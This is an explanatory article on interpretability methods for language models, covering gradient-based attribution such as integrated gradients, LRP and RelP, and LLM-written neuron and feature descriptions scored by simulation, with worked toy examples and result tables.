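# Gradient-Based Attribution and Prompting as Ways to Explain Model Components in Natural Language

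## What it means to explain a model component

Gradient-based attribution and prompting are two techniques for working out what a part of a neural network does. Attribution uses the network's derivatives (how much one number inside the network would change if another changed slightly) to estimate how much each word of an input contributed to some internal number. Prompting means asking a language model to describe in ordinary language what the part does. Researchers apply both mainly to large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

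Researchers need such techniques because nobody writes a language model's internal rules. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A finished model is billions of numbers, and whatever leads it to an answer is somewhere in the arithmetic. Researchers hope to describe one part of the model in a sentence that a person can read and check. Attribution and prompting help with different parts of that task, so it is a little misleading to think of them as rivals.

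### From tokens to logits

Most current language models are transformers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay the design out, a transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta that is small by today's standards but common in interpretability experiments, that list has 4,096 entries. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the model adds to it twice:

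vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The attention part moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights for that position and the earlier ones only, mixes their vectors according to those weights, and adds the result to the position's running vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on one position at a time. It multiplies the running vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length.

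After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by another matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

Because each step is an addition, the logits are a sum of direct contributions from the original token vector and every attention and MLP block. It is therefore reasonable to ask what one part contributed, but the answer isn't simple because a part in an early layer also changes the inputs to later layers.

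### Neurons, heads and learned features

A component is any part of the model that researchers can study separately, and its activation is the number it outputs at one token of one input. The most familiar kind is the neuron, one entry in the MLP's long inner list after the nonlinear function. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the MLP's output is the sum of those vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. So a neuron has a condition (whatever makes its activation large) and a consequence (the vector it adds).

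An attention head is one of several units that run in parallel in a layer's attention part, each with its own weights over earlier positions. Some heads have recognisable specialities. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) mentions heads that attend to adjacent tokens and heads that focus on rare words. It also mentions a method that uses only a head's parameters to measure how well the head maps countries to their capitals. A neuron adds a fixed vector scaled by one number, but a head adds a vector whose direction varies, so heads are poorly suited to methods that need one activation per token. Most description work concerns neurons and learned features.

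Researchers use learned features because single neurons are hard to describe. A neuron is often strongly active on several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. For example, a neuron that is active on state capitals might also be active on chess notation, so a one-line description of it must either list both or be wrong. The usual explanation is superposition, which holds that the model encodes many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. These directions overlap slightly, so any one neuron takes part in several of them. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis and cite work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own.

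If superposition is right, it makes sense to look for the directions themselves. Researchers can do this by training a small second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes the vector at one place in the model, expands it into a far longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original vector from the few nonzero entries. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and too much activity in the long list. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature, with its own direction and activation. One public set for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features for each layer, 32 times the length of the running vector.

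A transcoder applies the same method to a computation instead of a stored vector. It predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, again through a long list of mostly zero values, so its features can replace the MLP when someone wants to trace the model's steps.

Neither tool rebuilds the vectors exactly, and Barez and colleagues advise treating any set of SAE features as one workable decomposition among several, not as the model's true parts. Plain neurons are also more useful than their polysemanticity suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on choosing between singular and plural verbs. With about 200 neurons, chosen by a gradient method, left intact and all the others held at their average values, the model still preferred the correct verb almost as strongly. The choice of unit remains open, but most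 methods for describing a unit work for both neurons and learned features, because both have a numerical value at every token.

### Three questions about one component

Imagine a component that is active on the word "capital", but only when the name of a US state appears earlier in the text. It is active in "Texas grew fast and its capital is". It is inactive in "The firm raised capital in March", and also in a sentence about France and its capital. Here is what a researcher might record for the Texas sentence, with invented numbers:

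| Token | Activation at this token | Contribution to the activation at "capital" |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0 | 2.9 |
| grew | 0 | 0.0 |
| fast | 0 | 0.1 |
| and | 0 | 0.0 |
| its | 0 | 0.3 |
| capital | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| is | 0 | none possible |

The middle column tells the researcher at which tokens the component is active. Taken alone it suggests a component for the word "capital", which is wrong. The right-hand column tells which tokens made it active, and here "Texas" turns out to matter as much as "capital" itself. These are input attributions. The last token can't contribute, because information in a transformer only flows forwards. (Some gradient methods guarantee that the scores add up to the activation, as they do here. Others don't.)

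The table doesn't show how the component affects the model's output. To measure that, the researcher needs output contributions, one score for each candidate next token. For example, the component might raise the logit of "Austin" by 0.8 and lower the logit of "Texas" by 0.5. Both effects would appear after "is", one position later than the activation, because a later attention layer can carry the component's result forward.

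Given enough texts, someone could work out the dependence on Texas from activations alone. If they read fifty passages with "capital" highlighted, they might notice a state's name in all of them, but they might also miss it, particularly if the name appeared three sentences earlier. The attribution scores highlight the name directly.

Real components look much like this one. In the same study, Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers fifty questions of the type "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron in layer 23 stood out. An automatic system had already described it as active on the word "is" in references to state capitals, which is a description of where the neuron is active. The researchers then steered the neuron, meaning that they multiplied its activation by a chosen factor. Varying that factor between zero and two let them change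 the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. They labeled the neuron "say a capital", which describes its effect. Both labels seem to be right, but a reader who knew only that the neuron was active on "is" would have had little reason to guess that steering it could change the model's answer.

Sometimes the condition and the effect differ more than that. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. When they amplified it, the model produced more language about war. The two topics are related (trade wars, bidding wars), but neither is a good guide to the other, and the team found that descriptions based only on activating texts often failed to capture what a feature does to the output.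 Some features are easier to describe by their effect than by their inputs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports one that makes a model produce words about reputation, though the inputs on which it is active have no simple pattern.

### Scores and sentences

Attribution returns one number per token for one component on one input, so it has to be recomputed if "Texas" in the input is replaced with "Ohio". A description such as "active on 'capital' when a US state appears earlier" is a claim about every text the model could receive, so it can be wrong about inputs that nobody has tried. It implies that the component will also activate on "capital" after "Ohio" but not after "France", and that the distance between the two words matters little.

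A single set of scores can't determine which description is correct. A high score on "Texas" fits "any US state", "any place name", "any capitalised word" and "Texas and nothing else" equally well. Choosing between them takes more examples and some judgement about which generalisation is the natural one. Gradients don't supply that judgement, so something else has to interpret the scores and write the description.

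In practice, a language model nearly always writes the description. Feldhus and Kopf tabulate sixteen studies that describe neurons, heads, SAE features or circuits (groups of components that together carry out a task). Language models wrote the descriptions in fourteen of them, and people wrote them in the other two, both about circuits. The obvious reason is the number of components to describe. Llama 3.1 8B alone has about four million public SAE features.

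This is why attribution and prompting are not really alternatives to each other. Attribution is an alternative to other kinds of evidence, above all exemplars, which are texts on which the component is strongly active, usually with the activations marked, while prompting is an alternative to using a human annotator. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADAG* that the two techniques are also easy to combine. Marked exemplars and input attributions both attach a number to each token of a text, so a model that can write a description from one can use the other without any change to the procedure. Their system computes everything it can with gradients and still passes the scores to a language model at the end. They argue that this step would remain even if researchers could fully reverse-engineer a model, because people still could not read an exact formal account of its parts.

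That argument assumes that a good sentence exists, which may not always be true. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts that humans have no word for. In that case, the scores could be accurate and every available description poor.

### Two kinds of prompting

The word "prompting" covers two quite different procedures in this field.

In the more common approach, researchers show evidence to an outside language model, the explainer. Feldhus and Kopf trace this approach to Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2023 used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The explainer has no access to the model under study. It receives only texts with numbers or markings on them and proposes a pattern, much as a person would, so it can't recover anything the evidence leaves out. If the evidence is activations alone, our imaginary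 component will look like one for "capital" unless the explainer happens to detect the states.

In the other procedure, a researcher prompts the studied model to explain its own component. The researcher takes the component's vector, such as an SAE feature's direction, and inserts it into the model in place of an ordinary token, inside a prompt that asks what this "word" means. The model's continuation serves as the explanation, so the procedure needs no exemplars. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer such questions. For a direction active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right answer would be "city names". Their main hypothesis, which they call privileged access, is that a model trained to explain its own internals will do so more accurately than a different model trained to explain those same internals.

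The two kinds of prompting partly overlap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned copy is no longer quite the model under study. They also took their training answers from Neuronpedia, a public library of feature descriptions written by outside explainers, so the self-describing model was trained on the other method's output.

A model that describes its own components better than other models do isn't necessarily introspecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers the more mundane explanation that a model already computes in its own system of vectors, while any other model first needs a translation. The difference may not matter much to someone who only wants accurate descriptions, but it matters more to anyone inclined to trust a model's account because the model is describing itself.

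A user can also simply type a question such as "Why did you say Austin?" into a chat window. This requires no access to the model's internals, which Barez and colleagues consider its main practical advantage. But the user cannot specify a particular neuron or feature, and the reply may be a fluent reconstruction of how a person would have reasoned, with no connection to the computation that produced the answer.

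## How gradients trace a component's activity to input tokens

In the invented Texas example, "Texas" contributed 2.9 to the component's activation at "capital". One way to measure this contribution is to delete "Texas", run the model again and see how far the activation falls. This takes a separate run for every token in every text. Gradients estimate all the tokens' contributions at once, but the estimates can be badly wrong, and most methods in use today try to correct them.

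### From sensitivity to contribution

Nobody can change the word "Texas" by a small amount. But the vector that the model looks up for it, the token's embedding, is a list of numbers, and those can change by any amount. Let *a* be the activation of one component at one position, and let xᵢ be the embedding of token i. The gradient of *a* with respect to xᵢ is a list of derivatives:

∇ᵢa = (∂a/∂xᵢ₁, ∂a/∂xᵢ₂, …)

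The gradient for a token has one entry for each number in the token's embedding. Each entry is the rate at which the activation would change if that number rose slightly and the others stayed the same. Software computes the gradient by working backwards from the activation through the model's calculations, multiplying the derivatives of the steps. One backward pass yields the gradient for every token in the text.

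The simplest score for a token is the length of its gradient vector, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as a measure of sensitivity. A length is never negative, so a token that suppressed the component can get the same score as one that activated it. Sensitivity also differs from contribution, because an input with a small gradient can still supply most of the activation. For example, if the activation is 5x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 10, the gradients are 5 and 1, but x₂ supplies 10 of the total 10.5.

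Gradient times input deals with both faults by bringing in the embedding itself:

score of token i = xᵢ · ∇ᵢa

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives one number per token. In the example, the scores are 0.5 and 10, exactly what each input contributed, and the method is exact for any weighted sum. A component deep in a language model isn't a weighted sum of embeddings, so the method in effect replaces it with one that has the same slope at the current input, and the scores are only as accurate as that approximation.

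A component that needs two things at once, as the "capital" component does, can be written as a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When both inputs are 1, the activation and both derivatives are also 1. Gradient times input therefore gives scores of 1 and 1, which add up to twice the activation. The constant −1 accounts for the excess, but it belongs to no token. The scores happen to match the effects of removal here, because setting either input to zero would lower the activation by 1. If x₂ were 0.5, the scores would be 1 and 0.5, but removing either input would lower the activation by 0.5.

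A different failure occurs with a = min(x, 1), which rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the activation of 1 is due entirely to x, but the gradient is 0, so the score is also 0. This problem, called saturation, is common in transformers. For example, an attention weight that is already close to 1 hardly changes when its inputs change.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient of min(x, 1) is useless at 2 but informative on the way there. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

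score of token i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢa(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With a baseline of zero, the line for min(x, 1) runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole activation. For the ReLU function, the gradients are 0 until both inputs pass 0.5 and are 1 after that, so each input gets a score of 0.5.

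In both cases the scores add up to the difference between the activation at the real input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. But removing either input of the ReLU function still lowers its output by 1, not 0.5. No method could give scores that are complete and also match the effect of removing each input here, since two scores of 1 can't add up to 1. Complete scores divide the total difference among the inputs, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the activation would fall by half without that token.

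Researchers also have to choose a baseline. An all-zero embedding is simple but corresponds to no word. When a task has matched sentences, researchers often use one as the baseline for the other, such as "The parent" for "The parents". The scores then explain only the difference between the two sentences, so any token they share gets a score of zero, however much it affects the component.

The other drawback is the extra computation, because software approximates the integral by sampling points on the line, and each point needs its own backward pass. Arora and colleagues used ten points in their neuron experiments. Ten evenly spaced points give an estimate between 0.8 and 1 for min(x, 1), depending on what derivative the software assigns at the corner.

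### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) changes the rules of the backward pass to get complete scores from a single pass. Researchers first used it to find which pixels led to an image classifier's answer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to measure the association between any two neurons.

The procedure starts with the number that needs explaining, here the component's activation, and labels it relevance. It then hands the relevance back one layer at a time, and the total has to stay the same:

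sum of relevance in the earlier layer = sum of relevance in the later layer

When a layer computes a weighted sum, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. Functions such as ReLU act on one number at a time, so the relevance doesn't need to be divided among inputs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the identity rule, which passes relevance through these functions unchanged. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, this rule gives x a score of 1 without requiring an integral.

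None of this looks much like a gradient, but the two are close relatives. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a version of LRP that is simply input times gradient, with altered derivatives at the nonlinear steps:

R = x ⊙ ∇̃a

Here ⊙ denotes multiplication of matching entries, and the tilde marks the altered gradient. A token's score is the sum of its entries in R.

Products need a separate rule because gradient times input credits each factor with the entire product. For a = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the activation is 6. The derivative is 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so gradient times input gives each input 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradient gives each input 3, which restores the total of 6 and matches integrated gradients from a zero baseline.

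Attention involves two multiplications. The model first multiplies a query vector from the current position by a key vector from each earlier position to get scores. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights, and the model then multiplies each weight by a value vector from the corresponding position. According to the summary of competing methods in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), AttnLRP, a 2024 version of LRP for transformers, halves the gradient at both multiplications and leaves the derivative of softmax unchanged.

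### RelP and the linearised model

Relevance patching, or RelP, applies LRP's rules to components inside the model. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list a rule for each kind of step in a transformer. Most of them treat part of the calculation as a constant during the backward pass:

| Step | Calculation | What RelP treats as constant | Problem with the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
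| Normalisation | vector ÷ its overall size | the size | credit disappears |
| SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1 | σ(x) | credit doesn't match the output |
| Attention | sum of weight × value | the weights | credit travels by two routes and the total drifts |
| Gate | product of two numbers | half of the product | credit doubles |

Doubling a vector also doubles the size it is divided by, so the normalised result barely changes. The slope in that direction is therefore zero, and the gradient-times-input scores cancel out to almost nothing. The normalisation rule prevents this by treating the size as a constant.

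Gates cause the opposite problem by inflating the attribution. In Llama's MLPs, each neuron's activation is a product of two weighted sums, one of them passed through SiLU. Arora and colleagues prove that when the sigmoid σ(x) inside SiLU is treated as a constant, gradient times input gives exactly twice the neuron's activation. The attribution along a path through ten such MLPs would be about a thousand times its correct value. Halving the gradient at every gate prevents this.

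The methods compare as follows on the three small functions:

| Function and input | Activation | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from zero | RelP's rules | Loss if one input becomes zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 1 for either |
| min(x, 1) at 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ at (2, 3) | 6 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 6 for either |

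RelP doesn't fix the first case, because −1 of the credit still goes to a constant. This hardly matters inside Llama, since its layers add no constants. SAE features usually do have one, so their scores may not add up to the feature's activity.

Arora and colleagues, who developed RelP at about the same time, describe it as ordinary gradient attribution on a replacement model. The replacement changes only the derivatives, so it produces the same activations and logits as the original on the text in question. Normalisation, SiLU and attention weights are all frozen at their values for that text, so every remaining step is a weighted sum or a gate, and the scores add up after one backward pass.

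This linearised model is the basis of much current circuit tracing, in which researchers follow the chain of components behind one answer. *ADAG*, the description system by Arora and colleagues, computes its input attributions from it:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ, with the derivative from the linearised model

The formula is again gradient times input, and the corrections change only how the derivative is computed. The frozen values come from one text, so each new text needs a new linear model.

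### What frozen attention hides

Queries and keys determine how much weight an attention head gives each earlier position, while values determine what information the head takes from it. In the linearised model, no gradient flows through the queries and keys, so all the attribution passes through the values.

Suppose a head at "capital" places 0.9 of its attention on "Texas", and the information there would add 3 to the component's activation with a weight of 1. The head contributes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, all of which counts toward the score for "Texas". Now suppose the head attended to "Texas" only because the word "its" came before "capital", and that without "its" the weight would have been 0.1. Deleting "its" would cut the contribution from 2.7 to 0.3, but the score for "its" through this head is zero. From the scores alone, a researcher would learn what information arrived and where it came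 from, but not why the head attended there.

That loss matters to anyone who wants to state the condition under which a component is active, because "its" is part of the condition. The ordinary gradient isn't a dependable substitute, though, because it shrinks as a head attends more firmly to one position, and so it reveals less about why the head attends there. With two positions to choose from, the derivative of an attention weight A with respect to its score is A(1 − A), which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99.

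AttnLRP still propagates through queries and keys but divides the credit between the factors at each multiplication. GIM, a 2026 method by Edin and colleagues, also makes the softmax less sharp in the backward pass, so that an attention weight near 1 still has a usable derivative. With either method, "its" may receive a score. But the scores are harder to interpret, because a token may now score for supplying information, steering attention, or both.

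### Attention heads and transcoder features

With its weights frozen, an attention head is just a sum over earlier positions, and each term in the sum can be read off separately. Let *e* be the vector that a later feature uses to read from the residual stream. Then position s contributes to the feature at position t, through one head:

attention weight from t to s × (e · W r_s)

Here r_s is the running vector at position s, and W is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to find the pairs of heads and tokens that contribute unusually strongly to a feature. The formula assigns credit to a position and not strictly to the word there, because by the middle of the model r_s also contains information that earlier heads brought in from other words.

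By 2024 researchers were already using this trick to follow SAE features in GPT-2 Small back through several attention layers. They had to stop when the trail reached an MLP, whose nonlinear function allows no such exact split. Transcoders offer a way through. A transcoder feature reads from the residual stream with one fixed vector, *e*, and writes to it with another, *d*. If normalisation is left aside, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position is:

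activation of the earlier feature × (d · e)

The earlier feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by d · e. The activation depends on the text, but d · e depends only on the weights, so we can calculate it without running the model. If d · e is 0.5, the feature contributes 2 when its activation is 4 and 0.5 when its activation is 1.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues also try to explain features from the fixed products alone, without any texts, and find that this can mislead. A large product shows that one feature would activate another if it were active, but the right context may never occur. Many of the products also seem to be noise. The team therefore keeps only statistical outliers, then runs the model to check that each candidate token activates the feature.

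The simple product also covers just the direct route from one feature to the other. To include the routes through layers in between, the team inserts a matrix J of derivatives, computed with the nonlinear steps frozen:

activation of the earlier feature × (d · J e)

This is more reliable, but J changes with the text, so the clean separation between an activation and a fixed weight is gone.

### From a component to the logits

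To measure a component's effect on the model's output, researchers use the same recipe in the other direction. They multiply the activation by the derivative of a logit:

output contribution to candidate token j = a × ∂(logit of j)/∂a

The imaginary component had an activation of 6.0 and raised the logit of "Austin" by 0.8, so the derivative is about 0.13. It lowered the logit of "Texas" by 0.5, which gives a derivative of about −0.08. For a transcoder feature, the calculation is the same as above, except that the candidate token's output vector replaces *e*.

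Tracing many components to the input takes more backward passes than measuring their contributions to the output. A backward pass starts from one number and gives its derivatives with respect to everything that came before it, so one pass from the logit of "Austin" gives the output contribution of every component in the model. Input attributions need a separate pass for each component, because each pass has to start from a different activation. Arora and colleagues say these repeated passes are one source of inefficiency in their neuron tracing. They reduce the work by discarding most neurons first. In the state-capital experiments, they kept only neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total for the top five logits.

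### How closely the scores match measured effects

A gradient score is an estimate of what would happen under an intervention, so researchers can check it by intervening. In activation patching, they run the model on one text, overwrite a component's activation with its value from a second text, and record how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates the same change from gradients:

estimated effect = (activation on the second text − activation on the first) × ∂(output measure)/∂(activation)

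RelP keeps this formula and replaces the derivative with its altered version. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with actual patching on 100 pairs of sentences such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", where the model should continue with "Anna". In the second text of each pair, the two names swap roles. These are the correlations with the measured effects for four of the eight models, with the plain gradient first and RelP second:

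| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

For the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, the plain gradient was no better than guessing, and RelP almost entirely fixed this. The plain gradient did better than RelP in only one case across the eight models, the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small.

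RelP did worse on Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, where its best correlation was 0.62. It scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on Qwen2 0.5B, a much smaller model from the same family, which suggests that the drop is due to size and not architecture. One model is weak evidence for that, but current frontier models are far larger than any of these, so the near-perfect figures for GPT-2 probably shouldn't be assumed to hold for them.

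The team also left attention unfrozen in these runs. The correlations therefore support RelP's rules for normalisation, activation functions and gates, but they don't test the fully linearised model that circuit tracers use.

Arora and colleagues froze attention in their verb-agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. Using the gradient method RelP, they found about 200 neurons that were enough to preserve the model's choice of verb. Integrated gradients used ten times as many backward passes and needed more neurons to do as well. But RelP brought no improvement for SAE features of the residual stream.

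It was also smaller on a public benchmark. For connections between whole attention heads and MLPs in the same model, the team measured how much the behaviour of the selected parts differed from the full model's. Lower scores are better, and random selection gets 0.74. RelP and a method based on the plain gradient both averaged 0.08, and a version of integrated gradients averaged 0.10.

All of these experiments measure how components affect the model's output. Input attributions use the same kind of backward pass, but it runs from a component to the input tokens, so these experiments are only indirect evidence that the attributions are accurate.

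### Learned masks

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues train the scores directly instead of repairing the gradient again. Each component starts with a score of zero. At every training step, the method picks a random number k and converts the scores into a mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A component with weight 1 works normally, one with weight 0 takes its value from a second, counterfactual text, and weights in between mix the two. The method then measures how strongly the model still favors the right answer and adjusts the scores to improve the result. Because k keeps changing, training produces a single ranking that has to work for both small and large sets of components.

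The team compared methods on whole attention heads and MLP blocks, across twelve combinations of model and task. These are averages on the benchmark's validation set:

| Method | Backward passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 100 to 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP, attention frozen | 100 to 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP, attention not frozen | 100 to 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
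| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 100 to 1,000 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Learned mask | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

CPR, the benchmark's main measure, is how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains when only the top-ranked components work normally, averaged over sets of increasing size. The full model scores 1, so a CPR of 2.06 means the model often favours the right answer more strongly with only the selected components working normally than with all of them. The selected components are therefore effective, but they don't obviously give a more accurate account of the model.

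The team acknowledges the problem and adds compactness, a measure that counts only whether the right answer still scores above the wrong one and gives small sets more weight. The learned mask scores only slightly higher than integrated gradients on this measure. For connections between components, the learned mask has a much larger lead in CPR (6.59 against 1.61), but integrated gradients scores higher on compactness (0.94 against 0.83).

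RelP's poor performance here is hard to reconcile with its success on neurons. The rankings disagreed mainly about MLP blocks, which are much coarser units than neurons. Attention also seems to be part of the explanation. RelP did somewhat better once gradients could flow through queries and keys, and AttnLRP, which has a rule for that path, did much better still. The team didn't test RelP on individual neurons, so freezing attention might do less harm there.

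Patching components one at a time measures the effects that gradient scores are meant to approximate, but it did not produce the best ranking. On the test set it fell short of the learned mask by an average of 0.92 in CPR, a wider margin than for integrated gradients (0.77) or AttnLRP (0.74). The likely reason is that components interact. If either of two heads can supply the same information, removing one changes nothing and both look unimportant, although the model needs at least one of them. A method can therefore be good at predicting what each component does alone without being good at ranking components for joint use, and vice versa.

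The team proves that the learned mask's first training step, under the simplest form of gradient descent, is on average a reweighted version of integrated gradients. But learning the mask requires a collection of paired texts and produces one ranking for a whole task. To find out how much "Texas" contributed to one component in one sentence, a researcher would still use a backward pass.

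## How a prompted language model writes and scores a description

Most published descriptions of components come from a procedure that uses no gradients. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced it, and most later work keeps its six steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and record the component's activation at every token.
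2. Keep the texts with the highest activations as exemplars.
3. Mark the active tokens in each exemplar.
4. Give the marked exemplars to the explainer and ask for a short description of the pattern.
5. Give the description, without the exemplars, to the simulator, and ask it to predict the activation at every token of some other texts.
6. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the true activations.

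In the original work, GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that the team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and found that strongly activating texts led to better descriptions than random ones.

### Grading a description by simulation

The simulator gives a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and its prediction for a token is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. If 0 has a probability of 0.8 and 10 has a probability of 0.2, the prediction is 2. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

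r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²)

The sums run over all tokens t, and ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true values, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation.

Take the imaginary component that is active on "capital" when a US state appears earlier, and suppose that the explainer has described it correctly. The simulator might still expect a little activity on the state's name, because the description mentions states. These are invented numbers for a text of six tokens:

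| Token | True activation | Simulated | True minus average | Simulated minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 0 | 2 | −1.33 | 0.33 | −0.44 |
| moved | 0 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.67 | 2.22 |
| its | 0 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.67 | 2.22 |
| capital | 8 | 8 | 6.67 | 6.33 | 42.22 |
| in | 0 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.67 | 2.22 |
| 1816 | 0 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.67 | 2.22 |

The products add up to 50.67, and the squared differences add up to 53.33 for the true activations and 51.33 for the simulated ones. The score is 50.67 / √(53.33 × 51.33), or 0.97.

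Suppose the explainer had written only "active on the word 'capital'". The simulator would predict 8 at "capital" and 0 everywhere else, for a perfect score of 1, so this description would score higher than the correct one even though it is too broad. If we add the text "The firm raised capital in March", where the component is inactive, the broad description's score over the twelve tokens drops to 0.67, while the correct one's stays at 0.97.

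The ranking therefore depends on whether the scoring texts include a case where the two descriptions lead to different predictions. Researchers usually mix top exemplars with a few random texts. Random texts seldom contain "capital", so the broad description's error rarely lowers its score. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, made the same criticism in a July 2024 post. Its example was a feature active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

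Even a perfect correlation wouldn't reveal whether the component matters to the output. For that, Bills and colleagues devised ablation scoring, in which they overwrite the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities shift:

ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations) / (shift with the neuron's average activation)

If the predictions shift the probabilities by 0.02 and the constant average shifts them by 0.10, the score is 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht say the team mostly used the correlation, because it takes much less compute and seemed a reasonable substitute.

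### From GPT-2 to Llama

Most of the first descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. An independent test, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found high error rates even among the most confident descriptions.

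Part of the difficulty was that the neurons themselves were hard to describe. In a further experiment, Bills and colleagues changed the component to fit its description. They began with a random direction in the model's internal vectors and had GPT-4 describe it. Then they held the simulator's predictions fixed and used the gradient of the correlation to adjust the direction so that its activations correlated better with those predictions. After several rounds, such directions in layer 10 had an average score of 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the neurons in that layer.

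In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce kept the six steps but improved the explainer and the simulator. They described all 458,752 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. These neurons can have negative activations, so the team wrote separate descriptions for each neuron's most positive and most negative activations.

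Their main improvement was best-of-k selection. The explainer writes k descriptions, each from a different selection of 10 to 20 exemplars. The simulator scores each one on 20 strongly activating texts and five random ones, none of which the explainer was given, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring description. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The average score of the chosen description rises with k, but the gains shrink quickly.

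Scoring so many candidates with a large prompted model would have been slow, so the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the simulator. They also fine-tuned the explainer, GPT-4o mini, on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. For each neuron, the published database contains the best of 25 descriptions by this explainer. The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

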